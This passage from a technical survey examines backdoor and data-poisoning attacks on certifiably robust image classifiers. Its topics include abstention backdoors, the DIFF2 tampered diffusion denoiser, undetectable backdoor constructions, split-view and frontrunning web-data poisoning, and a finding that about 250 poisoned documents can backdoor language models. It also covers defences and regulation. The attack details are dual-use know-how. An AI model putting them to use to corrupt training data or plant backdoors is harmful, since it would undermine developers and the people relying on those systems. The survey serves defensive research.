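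The argument is about predictions, and an attacker who only wants the certifier to abstain has more ways to succeed. Suppose the nearest input with a different prediction is 0.06 away from x, so the certifier can certify x at ε = 0.05. Moving x by 0.02 towards that input doesn't change the prediction but reduces the distance to 0.04, so the certifier must abstain. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, used small test-time changes in this way to make certified models reject inputs, without any poisoning. A certificate at 2ε would rule this out in principle, because everything within ε of the altered input is within 2ε of the original. A certifier with loose bounds might still fail to find the proof.

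A trigger for abstentions could therefore be much fainter than a white square. Lorenz and colleagues used only the square, and nobody seems to have tested how faint a trigger can be and still work on a model trained on poisoned data.

### Traffic signs, a deeper network and other certifiers

MNIST is an easy data set, so Lorenz and colleagues repeated the random-label attack on photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, using a network with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Certification is harder on these photographs, and the table gives results for ε = 0.005, slightly more than one brightness level.

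| Training method | Ordinary images, clean training data | Ordinary images, poisoned | Triggered images, clean training data | Triggered images, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.7% | 38.4% | 47.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | 62.5% | 56.4% | 63.1% | 17.5% |
| Provable | 83.2% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 40.8% |

The attack still works, but without provable training it lowers the certification rate on ordinary images by 6 to 8 points, so the backdoor is less well hidden than on MNIST. Accuracy on ordinary signs drops by only about one point, which few developers would question. Accuracy on triggered signs drops from above 90% to about 30%.

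With provable training, accuracy on triggered signs averaged 29.1% across the models for two values of ε. At the smaller ε, 40.8% of triggered signs had a certificate. Certification rates were similar at ε = 0.010, at 32.2% with the attack and 73.4% without it. The rise in certificates at larger ε seen on MNIST did not appear here, but two small values of ε are a weak test.

The attack had less effect on a deeper network with six convolutional layers. At ε = 0.005, certificates covered 20% of ordinary signs and 10% of triggered ones, compared with 50% and 32% at ε = 0.003. At ε = 0.01, the certifier could prove nothing, with or without poison. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the attack has no inherent limit on model size, because making the poison does not depend on the network. This is true of the attacker's effort, but the attack did clearly less damage in this test, and the certifier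 was already close to useless.

They also ran another certifier, DeepPoly, on the poisoned MNIST models. For adversarial training at ε = 0.02, it certified 91.5% of ordinary images and 15.8% of triggered ones, almost the same as before. This is weak evidence that the attack works on certifiers in general, because both programs use linear bounds and were run on the same networks. Lorenz and colleagues thought similar backdoors were likely against randomized smoothing. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) later reported one, which acts through an image-cleaning model placed in front of the classifier.

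### What each abstention costs

How much harm an abstention does depends on the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues describe it with two formulas, in which a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains:

u_total = (1 − a)·u_model + a·u_fallback

c_total = c_model + a·c_fallback

The first gives the system's average utility, such as its accuracy, and the second gives its average cost per input. Every input incurs the model's cost because the system runs the model first.

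Suppose a person handles every input on which the certifier abstains. The model and certifier take 0.01 seconds per input and are right 99% of the time, while the person takes 10 seconds and is right 95% of the time. If the attack raises the abstention rate from 5% to 85%, accuracy falls only from about 99% to 96%, but the average time per input rises from 0.51 seconds to 8.51, almost 17 times as long.

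On a normal day, the person has 500 inputs to check, which takes about an hour and twenty minutes. During the attack there are 8,500, which would take nearly 24 hours. Someone working eight hours a day could handle 2,880 of them, so the backlog would grow by more than 5,600 a day. The system would still be accurate, but most of its answers would arrive late or never.

A simple automatic fallback avoids the backlog but gives worse answers. If the fallback were right 60% of the time, accuracy would fall from 97% to 66%. Some systems refuse to act instead. For example, a login system might turn the user away, and a self-driving car might stop.

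The overall abstention rate reaches 85% only if nearly every input carries the trigger. If only a tenth do, and the system abstains on 85% of those and 5% of the rest, the overall rate is 13% and the cost is about 2.6 times normal. The attacker must therefore either send a great deal of traffic or get the trigger into other people's inputs. Lorenz and colleagues suggest a way to do the second against an app store that scans submissions for malware. The attacker hides the trigger in a code library that many developers use, so that ordinary submissions end up in the queue for manual review.

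In the paper's other example, a supplier sells a carmaker a traffic-sign model with a backdoor triggered by a sticker. Any car that comes to a sign with the sticker has to hand control to the driver. One sticker is enough to cause trouble at that spot, whatever the average abstention rate.

Lorenz and colleagues recommend a fallback that can handle the system's full load. This is sound advice, but expensive to follow if the fallback is a team of people who would normally see one input in twenty.

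### Defences designed for other backdoors

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences, all designed for backdoors that change the predicted class.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them, and then trains the network a little more on clean data. In an MNIST model trained in the ordinary way on poisoned data, removing 96 of the 128 neurons in the second-to-last layer raised the certification rate on triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, and accuracy on them from 29.3% to 63.6%. The certification rate on ordinary images was 90.8%, so most of the gap remained.

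Removing only 32 neurons raised the certification rate almost as much, to 36.3%, but accuracy on triggered images was 25.2%. So at least 11% of those images were certified with a wrong answer. A developer who tracked only the certification rate would count them as part of the recovery.

*Neural Cleanse* searches, for each class, for the smallest change that makes the network assign every clean image to that class. An unusually small change for one class suggests a backdoor. It did not detect this backdoor, as expected, because random labels do not steer triggered images towards any one class. Trojan network detection failed for a similar reason. It constructs an input that strongly activates the network's neurons and checks whether the class scores change sharply, but with this backdoor all the scores changed by similar amounts.

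All three defences examine the trained model. Lorenz and colleagues did not test defences that filter the training data, although images with a white square and mostly wrong labels would be a natural target for such a filter. An attacker could make the trigger fainter, but the attack needs random labels, most of which will be wrong.

Finding the trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. Abad and colleagues applied defences against conventional backdoors, which have a target class, until the original trigger succeeded no more often than chance. Other patterns that looked different but moved the network's internal representation in a similar direction still produced the target class more than 90% of the time. A random-label backdoor has no target class to test for, so it is unknown whether it can also remain after its original trigger stops working.

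Lorenz and colleagues want guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain, and proofs that cover attacks during training. FullCert, a later system with Lorenz as first author, attempts to provide such proofs.

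## A backdoored denoiser inside a certified defence

Some certified systems use a second trained component, a denoiser, to remove noise from each input before the classifier processes it. Developers usually download a pretrained denoiser, so they know little about its training. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the denoiser can take away certificates on chosen inputs without changing the classifier.

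### Denoised smoothing

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) proposed applying randomized smoothing to an existing classifier by putting a denoiser in front of it, instead of training a new classifier on noisy images. For each noisy copy x + δ, the system computes

f(x + δ) = f_clf(denoise(x + δ)),

where f_clf is the ordinary classifier. The certifier then counts votes as usual. The certificates remain valid, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier.

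Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. To train a diffusion model, the developer mixes a clean image x with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where α_t gets smaller as the step number t rises, so later steps contain more noise. The network learns to predict the noise, which is enough to estimate the original image. Generating a new picture means starting from pure noise and applying the network hundreds of times. Denoised smoothing needs only one application, at the step where the noise matches the smoothing noise, σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t. For σ = 0.5, that is the step with α_t = 0.8.

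Applying the denoiser once is faster than the usual repeated process and gave better results. Each repetition adds a little fresh noise, and the model then fills in details that were not in the original. Carlini and colleagues note that this means the denoiser has to decide what the picture shows, which is part of the classification task. Even a single pass accounts for nearly all the computation. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet image and 11 seconds to classify them.

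The results show why developers might accept this drawback. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. They did this without training any models. On CIFAR-10, they used a diffusion model that OpenAI had published and a classifier from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

The certified radii now depend on two training runs, and the denoiser's has a large effect. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.25. An ordinary classifier correctly labelled 79% of the images this denoiser cleaned at that noise level, but only 16% at σ = 0.5. A denoiser trained on the full range of noise levels gave 86% and 72%. *NADD* (2026), a paper on a newer way to clean inputs with diffusion models, identifies the key assumption behind denoised smoothing, which is that the cleaned images should come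 from the same distribution as the originals. A backdoor can make this assumption fail only on the attacker's inputs.

### How DIFF2 preserves its trigger

*Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, by Li, Pang and colleagues, describes such a backdoor, DIFF2. The attacker can plant it by tampering with a model or poisoning data.

The attacker trains a backdoored diffusion model and offers it for download. A developer checks that it performs as advertised and puts it in front of a classifier that the attacker has never had access to. Developers have good reason to download a diffusion model, since training one from scratch can take more than two weeks on eight graphics cards.

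To poison data, the attacker contaminates a small share of the images that a developer uses to fine-tune a genuine downloaded model. Fine-tuning means training the model further to adapt it to a particular kind of image.

Both versions use the same trigger, a faint pattern r that covers the whole image. Blending it into an image x gives

x_r = (1 − w)x + wr,

with w = 0.05 by default, so the result is 95% original image and 5% pattern.

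The attacker first uses gradient descent to compute a single pattern r, shared by all images, so that a stand-in classifier, usually a ResNet-18, misclassifies images containing it. At this stage r is an ordinary test-time perturbation, and a clean denoiser removes most of its effect. With a clean diffusion model denoising its inputs, the target classifier (a ResNet-50) misclassified 11.6% of CIFAR-10 images containing r, compared with 10.8% of ordinary images.

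The attacker then keeps r fixed and fine-tunes the diffusion model to minimize

(noise-prediction error on ordinary images) + λ · (noise-prediction error on triggered images),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Both terms are the standard training loss, applied to different images. A clean model has no reason to treat the pattern as part of a picture, so it tends to remove the pattern along with the noise. The tampered model has learned that pictures may contain the pattern, and it restores both. The classifier then receives an image with the perturbation still in it.

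The denoiser therefore never has to turn a harmless picture into a harmful one. Li and colleagues also trained a denoiser to turn images carrying a 5×5 trigger patch into adversarial examples. It fooled the classifier about as often as DIFF2, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.2% to 80.6%, and training often collapsed. DIFF2 is easier to train because its denoiser has the same task for every image, which is to return what was there before the noise.

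### Certified accuracy with a tampered denoiser

Li and colleagues certified 500 test images from each data set and report using σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. The attacker in these tests supplied the tampered denoiser. The table gives certified accuracy with a clean denoiser and with a tampered one.

| Data set | Radius | Ordinary images, clean denoiser | Ordinary images, tampered | Triggered images, clean denoiser | Triggered images, tampered |
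|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 61.4% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.3% | 44.2% | 46.7% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 28.8% | 25.6% | 27.4% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 17.3% | 15.4% | 16.6% | 4.7% |

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the tampered denoiser lowered certified accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on ordinary images and by 51 points on triggered ones. A developer who certified the system on 500 ordinary images before release would be unlikely to notice the 1.6-point drop, because an accuracy near 60% measured on that many images varies by about two points by chance.

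On triggered CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy doubles from 8.7% at radius 0.5 to 17.4% at radius 1.0. This cannot happen with a single smoothed classifier, because any image certified at radius 1.0 is also certified at 0.5. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger perturbation disrupts the trigger, but certifying at a larger radius does not add a larger perturbation to the image. Stronger noise could disrupt the trigger, so perhaps they used a larger σ for the rows at radius 1.0. They also report a significance level of 0.5, where 0.001 is usual, though with 10,000 copies this would change the radii by only a few hundredths. The attack clearly works, since certified accuracy on triggered images fell by more than 60% in every row, but the exact figures are uncertain.

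Some of the other triggered images probably received certificates for wrong answers, because the attacker chose the pattern to cause misclassification. Li and colleagues do not report these separately from abstentions.

### How large the trigger is

The blend changes each pixel value by w(r − x). If all values lie between 0 and 1, the change is at most 0.05, or about 13 on the usual 0–255 scale. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8. The typical difference between pattern and image is probably closer to 0.5 than to 1, which would make the norm about 1.4.

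That is well above 0.5 and probably above 1.0, so the trigger moves most images outside the radii in the table, as any trigger that changes a certified prediction must. The comparison could understate the gap, because Li and colleagues do not say whether they converted their radii to the usual pixel scale. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues halved their certified radii to convert them. If Li and colleagues did not, their radius of 0.5 is only 0.25 on the usual scale.

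The attacker can't shrink the trigger much, because it has to survive the noise. When Li and colleagues confined the pattern to 16×16 pixels, a quarter of the image, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time, no better than without a backdoor. Covering the whole image raised this to about 80%. They measured this in adversarial purification, a simpler use of diffusion models in which the system adds noise to an input, cleans it and classifies the result, without a vote or a proof.

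### Poisoned fine-tuning data

The attack's main results all come from tampered models. Li and colleagues tested poisoned fine-tuning data separately, and only for purification. They fine-tuned a clean diffusion model on CIFAR-10 data that they had partly contaminated with triggered images.

| Share of fine-tuning images poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary images | Triggered images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
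| 0.3% | 89.0% | 41.5% |
| 1% | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| 2% | 88.9% | 79.1% |

If the experiments used the full training set, 0.3% is only 150 images, whereas the 2021 attack on certified radii altered about 4,500 to weaken one class. It makes sense that such a small poisoned share is enough, because the poison does not have to work against the training objective. A diffusion model learns to reproduce the kinds of images in its training data, so the developer's fine-tuning teaches it to preserve the pattern.

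The standard diffusion loss doesn't use class labels, so the poisoned data has no wrong labels to find. Someone looking through the data would have to notice a faint overlay, identical in every poisoned image. The attacker still has to compute the pattern against a stand-in classifier and later get it into the system's inputs.

It is not clear how far poisoned data would lower certified accuracy. The trigger has to survive denoising in both purification and certification, so some loss is likely. Denoised smoothing uses a single denoising step, which also suggests a loss, because a tampered model fooled ResNet-50 on 88.9% of triggered images with one step and 81.7% with the multi-step process. But smoothing with σ = 0.5 may add more noise than purification does, and Li and colleagues did not run the certifier on a model backdoored through poisoned data alone.

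### Vision transformers

DIFF2 keeps the trigger in the image, but the trigger must also fool a classifier the attacker has never seen. Triggers computed against a ResNet-18 transferred well to other convolutional networks, which misclassified 78% to 79% of triggered CIFAR-10 images after purification. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, misclassified only 35%. When the attacker targeted a particular wrong class, the transformer assigned 10.4% of triggered images to it, about the share of test images that belong to that class.

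Carlini and colleagues used a vision transformer in their main CIFAR-10 system, so the attack as first designed might do much less damage to it than the certified results for ResNet-50 suggest. An attacker can narrow the gap by adding a transformer to the stand-in models. Doing so raised the misclassification rate to 57% and the rate for a chosen class to 36.5%. On ImageNet, a trigger computed against ResNet-18 alone fooled a transformer 46% of the time.

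### Countermeasures against DIFF2

Li and colleagues tested countermeasures only in purification. One was to limit how far the cleaned image may move from the input, which keeps a denoiser from adding a perturbation. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, the attack still succeeded on 85.6% of triggered images. This is unsurprising because the perturbation is already in the input, and keeping the cleaned image close to the input preserves it. The limit also cut accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples to 33.4%.

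Adversarial training of the classifier worked much better. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified 22.2% of triggered images, compared with 19.8% of ordinary images. An attacker who expects this defence can compute the pattern against an adversarially trained stand-in and raise the trigger strength w to 0.2. This brought the misclassification rate on triggered images back up to 49.5%, but at that strength the trigger can change a pixel value by 51 brightness levels and is probably easy to see.

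Pruning the neurons most sensitive to small perturbations removed the backdoor but made accuracy on ordinary images unacceptably low. That accuracy was below 25% by the time fewer than 20% of triggered images were classified as the attacker's chosen class.

Most detectors for backdoored diffusion models are designed for a different attack. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) describes backdoors in image generators, where a trigger in the initial random noise makes the model produce a picture chosen by the attacker. *PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) recovers triggers for backdoors that produce a designated output. DIFF2 puts its trigger in the input image and has no single output picture. Li and colleagues argue that an earlier detector of this kind, Elijah, would miss it for these reasons.

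They propose their own test, in which the developer adds so much noise to clean images that almost nothing is left, lets the diffusion model rebuild them, and classifies the results. A clean model should produce a wide mix of classes. A backdoored one may rebuild images with the trigger in them, and the classifier will then assign many of these to the attacker's target class. In a trial with ten clean and ten backdoored models, the results differed clearly when the attacker had a target class. They overlapped when the attacker wanted any wrong answer, as in the attack on certified accuracy.

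The certification results suggest a simpler check, which Li and colleagues did not test. Triggered images did almost as well as ordinary ones with a clean denoiser, so a developer could run two denoisers from unrelated suppliers and compare the predictions on each input. A trigger that only one denoiser preserves would often make the predictions differ. The check would roughly double the computation, and it would fail if both denoisers had been trained on the same poisoned data.

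### Smoothing a classifier that already has a backdoor

The opposite arrangement has a clean denoiser and a backdoored classifier. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) measured how often such backdoors keep working under smoothing. The table shows how many triggered images the classifier assigned to the attacker's class after a diffusion model cleaned their noisy copies.

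| Trigger | ℓ2 size | No smoothing | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1.04 | 79.7% | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Nine pixels | 3.08 | 99.3% | 87.7% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 30×30 square | 25.09 | 54.0% | 58.0% | 64.0% | 48.0% |

Smoothing with a clean denoiser erased the small triggers once the noise was strong enough, but the square survived at every noise level. These results are measured success rates, not certificates. At σ = 0.5 with 100,000 noisy copies, sampling limits certified radii to about 1.9. That is too small to cover the nine-pixel trigger, but the denoiser still removed it in all but 1.7% of cases.

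Without a denoiser, the success rates of some triggers rise misleadingly as the noise increases. At σ = 1.0, the single-pixel trigger had a 97% success rate, but the classifier was right on only 0.1% of ordinary images. The classifier was probably putting nearly every noisy image in the same class, with or without the trigger.

These attackers designed their backdoors for ordinary use, without smoothing. Sun and Kolter also built backdoors meant to stop working under smoothing, to challenge their own method for recovering hidden triggers. They did not test an attacker who trains a small trigger to survive the noise and the denoiser.

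Sun and Kolter's recovery method starts from a single clean image and uses gradient descent to find a small change that moves the smoothed classifier's prediction towards the suspected target class. If the same change also works on other images, the class probably has a backdoor. For the one-pixel and nine-pixel triggers, the recovered patterns fooled the original classifier on more than 99% of images. The method is limited to patch triggers, and Sun and Kolter say it does not work on backdoors that warp the image or apply a colour filter.

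### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical inspection will find. In one construction, the trainer adds a hidden check to any classifier, which reads part of the input as a digital signature and overrides the answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient test that only queries the model can distinguish it from the original. In another construction, for simple networks with one layer of random features, the backdoor is hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data, provided that certain lattice problems are hard. Even if a training method for such networks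 produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could supply one that looks identical to every efficient test but changes its answer when any input is altered slightly in the right way. No efficient certifier can therefore prove the honest network robust to changes that large without wrongly certifying the backdoored one too, because a difference in the results would tell them apart. Smoothing avoids this problem by certifying the vote over noisy copies of the input instead of the network itself, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that it neutralizes backdoors that need changes much smaller than the noise. A trainer who knows the noise level can plan for larger changes. These attacks require altering the model or rigging the random numbers used in training, but the data can be clean. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoned data would probably not give an undetectable backdoor,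 because existing statistical tests can find the traces it leaves.

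## How poison could reach a certified model's training data

Most of the attacks described so far require someone to alter or add training images. In experiments, the researchers edited a small benchmark data set themselves. An outsider could not do that to a developer's private copy of CIFAR-10, but developers who want larger certified radii often add extra training data, much of it from people they don't know.

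### Scraped images and pseudo-labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, started from a simple statistical model in which robustness needs far more examples than ordinary accuracy. If n₀ examples with d features each are enough for a reasonable ordinary classifier, useful accuracy under perturbations of size ε per feature requires at least roughly n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) examples, whatever the method, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ε = 0.25 and d/n₀ = 1,000,000, that is about 60 times n₀.

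Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples do not need human labels. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, uses it to label the rest, and then runs robust training on all the examples. In the statistical model, the final classifier is an average over all the examples, so occasional wrong labels and random noise largely cancel out. An attacker's changes would not cancel out if they all pointed in the same direction, as they do in the linear analysis of PACD.

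To test this on CIFAR-10, the team used a classifier to score pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They kept the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each class, 500,000 in all, so these scraped pictures made up ten elevenths of the training set. Adding them raised certified accuracy under randomized smoothing by 3 to 5 percentage points. For ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, it rose from 58.6% to 63.8%.

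The method tolerates a lot of irrelevant data. Certified accuracy still improved noticeably when only half the added pictures were relevant, although training with noise was more sensitive to irrelevant pictures than adversarial training was. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato et al., 2019) reported a 4% improvement over the previous best result after adding uncurated pictures from the same collection to adversarial training.

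Machine labelling partly protects against the random-label backdoor of Lorenz and colleagues, because the developer's own classifier would replace the attacker's false labels, mostly with correct ones. It does little against clean-label poison, which already looks like the class it is labelled as. Selecting the highest-scoring pictures might favour hypocritical perturbations, because these make pictures easier to classify. Carmon and colleagues did not test their method on deliberately poisoned data.

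### Generated images in certified training

Since 2023, the most common source of extra data has been diffusion models. The best results with these images come from Lipschitz-bounded networks, a family of certified models that none of the attacks in earlier sections targeted. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how they work. The developer builds the network so that its vector of class scores can change by at most L times the ℓ2 size of any change to the input. The certified radius is then

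(top score − runner-up's score) / (L√2).

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.34, the radius is 0.24. Computing it takes one ordinary pass through the network, and the guarantee is deterministic. The design fixes L, but the lead depends on the training data, so poison could in principle shrink these radii too.

In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added up to 10 million generated images to deterministic certified training. In each pass through the data, 70% of the images were generated. The largest improvement on CIFAR-10 was 5.28 points, for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, but it came from a network that had done unusually badly without the extra data. Generated images raised the best result by about 2 points, from 39.7% to 41.8%. Ten million images were rarely much better than 5 million.

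Later gains were larger. The next table shows certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) for three systems, from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023), *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

| System | Data set | Without generated images | With generated images | Gain (points) |
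|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Leino and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 69.2% | 78.1% | 8.9 |
| Hu, Leino and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 39.0% | 50.1% | 11.1 |
| Lai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 78.3% | 7.7 |
| Lai and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 40.2% | 49.1% | 8.9 |
| Lai and colleagues | ImageNet | 37.6% | 40.7% | 3.1 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 79.2% | 6.0 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | CIFAR-100 | 44.1% | 51.2% | 7.1 |

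On CIFAR-10, generated images raised the certified accuracy of each of the three systems by more than the 4 points gained from three years of better network design without them. They helped even more at larger radii. At 108/255, they raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy from 43.3% to 54.9%. Without them, enlarging the network from 64 million to 256 million weights lowered certified accuracy at that radius, because the larger network overfitted the small data set. The paper's best CIFAR-10 result, 81.7% at 36/255, came from a network with 512 million weights trained with generated images.

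Extra data is not always necessary. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, a LipNeXt network with two billion weights reached 41.2% without generated images, slightly more than Lai and colleagues achieved with them. Developers who train with interval or linear bounds often use only the benchmark's training set, as in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). But *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) acknowledges that Lipschitz-based methods lead on CIFAR-10 at the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

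Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Adding 4 million generated images to the original 50,000 doubles the set more than six times, so by that rule accuracy should rise by over 30 points, but the measured gain was about 8. Either the rule doesn't hold at this scale or generated images help much less than real ones. If generated images do help less, developers still have a strong incentive to collect real images from the web.

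### Shared archives and pre-trained parts

Several of these results depend on the same few files. Altstidl and colleagues used images that another team had generated for adversarial training. Lai and colleagues downloaded published collections for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson reused the images from the 2023 recipe. Anyone who altered a popular archive could affect several research groups at once.

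Building such an archive can take many steps. In the 2023 recipe, Hu, Leino and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the benchmark's training images and used it to generate pictures of each class. They then scored the pictures with a classifier and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. Training the diffusion model only on benchmark data limits an outsider's influence, but the classifier was trained on 940 million other images. An attacker could try to corrupt the classifier's training data, tamper with the diffusion model, or replace the finished archive.

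Replacing the archive would give the attacker the most control. The best version of the recipe used three generated images for every real one, so the archive supplied 75% of each training batch. Under the linear rule from the analysis of PACD, altering 75% of a class does 75% as much damage as altering all of it. The stability attack on adversarial training also began to have a clear effect at around 75%. None of these studies reports tampering or tests how a poisoned archive would affect certified accuracy.

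Randomized smoothing also depends on outside data when it uses pre-trained parts, such as those that Carlini and colleagues downloaded. More recently, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used a published diffusion model and a pre-trained classifier on ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* claims new best results for smoothing on three data sets. It trains the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors but still relies on a pre-trained denoiser.

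### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) shows two ways for an outsider to poison data that developers collect from the web. Both work because web content changes over time.

Split-view poisoning works on data sets that consist of web addresses and captions instead of the images. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the curator chose them. Some of the domains will have expired by then, and anyone can buy an expired domain and put different images at the old addresses. The study estimated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two very large sets of captioned images, for $60.

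Frontrunning poisoning targets sources such as Wikipedia, which publish snapshots for others to download. An attacker predicts when the snapshot process will reach an article and edits the article just beforehand. A volunteer may undo the edit minutes later, but the snapshot keeps it. The study estimated that an attacker could poison about 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. This figure is for text, whereas the certified models discussed here classify images.

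An attacker who poisons 0.01% of 400 million images controls 40,000 of them, nearly as many as the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The attacks on certified models poisoned larger shares of the training data, between 0.3% and 1% in the backdoor attacks and 10% in PACD's main experiment. Whether 40,000 images are enough depends on how many of them end up in the developer's final selection.

Suppose a developer uses the selection method of Carmon and colleagues to pick the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each of ten classes from a pool of 400 million images. The attacker puts a ship picture at each of the 40,000 addresses. If they all score highly enough, they fill 80% of the places for ships. After the developer adds CIFAR-10's 5,000 labelled ships, the attacker controls about 73% of the ship class for $60. This is the attacker's best case, since other ship pictures could take some of those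 places and a careful developer would limit how many images come from one domain. Still, an attacker can control a much larger share of one class than of the raw data.

A public list of addresses also helps PACD's attacker, who needs a copy of the rest of the training data, because anyone can download the listed pictures.

### Counting poisoned examples

The percentage of poisoned data may also be the wrong measure for backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models saw far more clean text. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

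If the same were true of image classifiers, a larger data set would give little protection against backdoors. The successful attacks on image models used similarly small numbers of poisoned images. Lorenz and colleagues needed 300 triggered images in their smallest MNIST test, and the smallest DIFF2 test probably used about 150. A network can learn to respond to a trigger without losing what it has learned from clean images, so the clean images may do little to counteract the poison. But the image experiments did not vary the size of the data set, so they cannot show whether an attack needs the same number of poisoned images as the data set grows.

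PACD probably does not follow this pattern. In the linear analysis, its damage depends on the poisoned share of the class, so 250 images would do less harm in a larger class.

The web-scale study and the language-model study together show that an outsider can get poison into large data sets and that a small number of examples can plant a backdoor. Neither study measured robustness certificates, so their results don't show how far the certified radii would fall.

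### What official texts ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* in March 2025. It classifies attacks and describes defences but imposes no requirements. The taxonomy lists randomized smoothing and formal verification among the defences against evasion, NIST's term for attacks that use test-time perturbations, and lists cleaning the training data among the defences against poisoning.

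In May 2025, security agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued more practical guidance, *AI Data Security*. It discusses both split-view and frontrunning poisoning, and advises organisations to record where data came from, verify it with hashes and digital signatures, and store it securely. This guidance is also voluntary.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, who must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. The obligations do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a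 July 2026 article in The National Law Review. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Neither Article 15 nor the joint guidance links the integrity of training data to robustness certificates, and the NIST taxonomy largely treats them as separate subjects. Article 15 names both poisoning and adversarial examples, but as separate threats. A developer could follow all three texts and report certified accuracy on held-out data without checking whether poisoning had reduced the certified radii.

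### Checks on the data and the trained model

A small test set from a trusted source is probably the most useful check. The developer might photograph the objects or buy images from a supplier with no connection to the training data. Held-out images from the collected data may carry the same poison, so they can't replace the trusted set. The trusted set can be small. With randomized smoothing at σ = 0.25, certified radii lie between 0 and 0.95, so the average over 100 images has a standard error below 0.05. The smallest drop PACD caused in the average radius for ships on CIFAR-10 was 0.21. Certifying 100 images in each of ten classes would take a little over four hours at the 2019 speed of 15 seconds per image, and far less for a Lipschitz-bounded network.

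This check would catch poison that weakens a class on ordinary images, if the developer knows roughly what to expect from a clean model. It would miss a backdoor, and it would miss an attack on one particular image unless that image was in the trusted set. Harmless differences between the trusted and training images, such as lighting or camera quality, could also lower the radii without any poison.

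Once the developer has certified the images, reporting ACR for each class requires no further certification, and it would expose an attack on a single class. A low figure is only a reason to investigate, though, because the class may just be hard to classify. If the poison weakened every class equally, comparing the classes would show nothing unusual.

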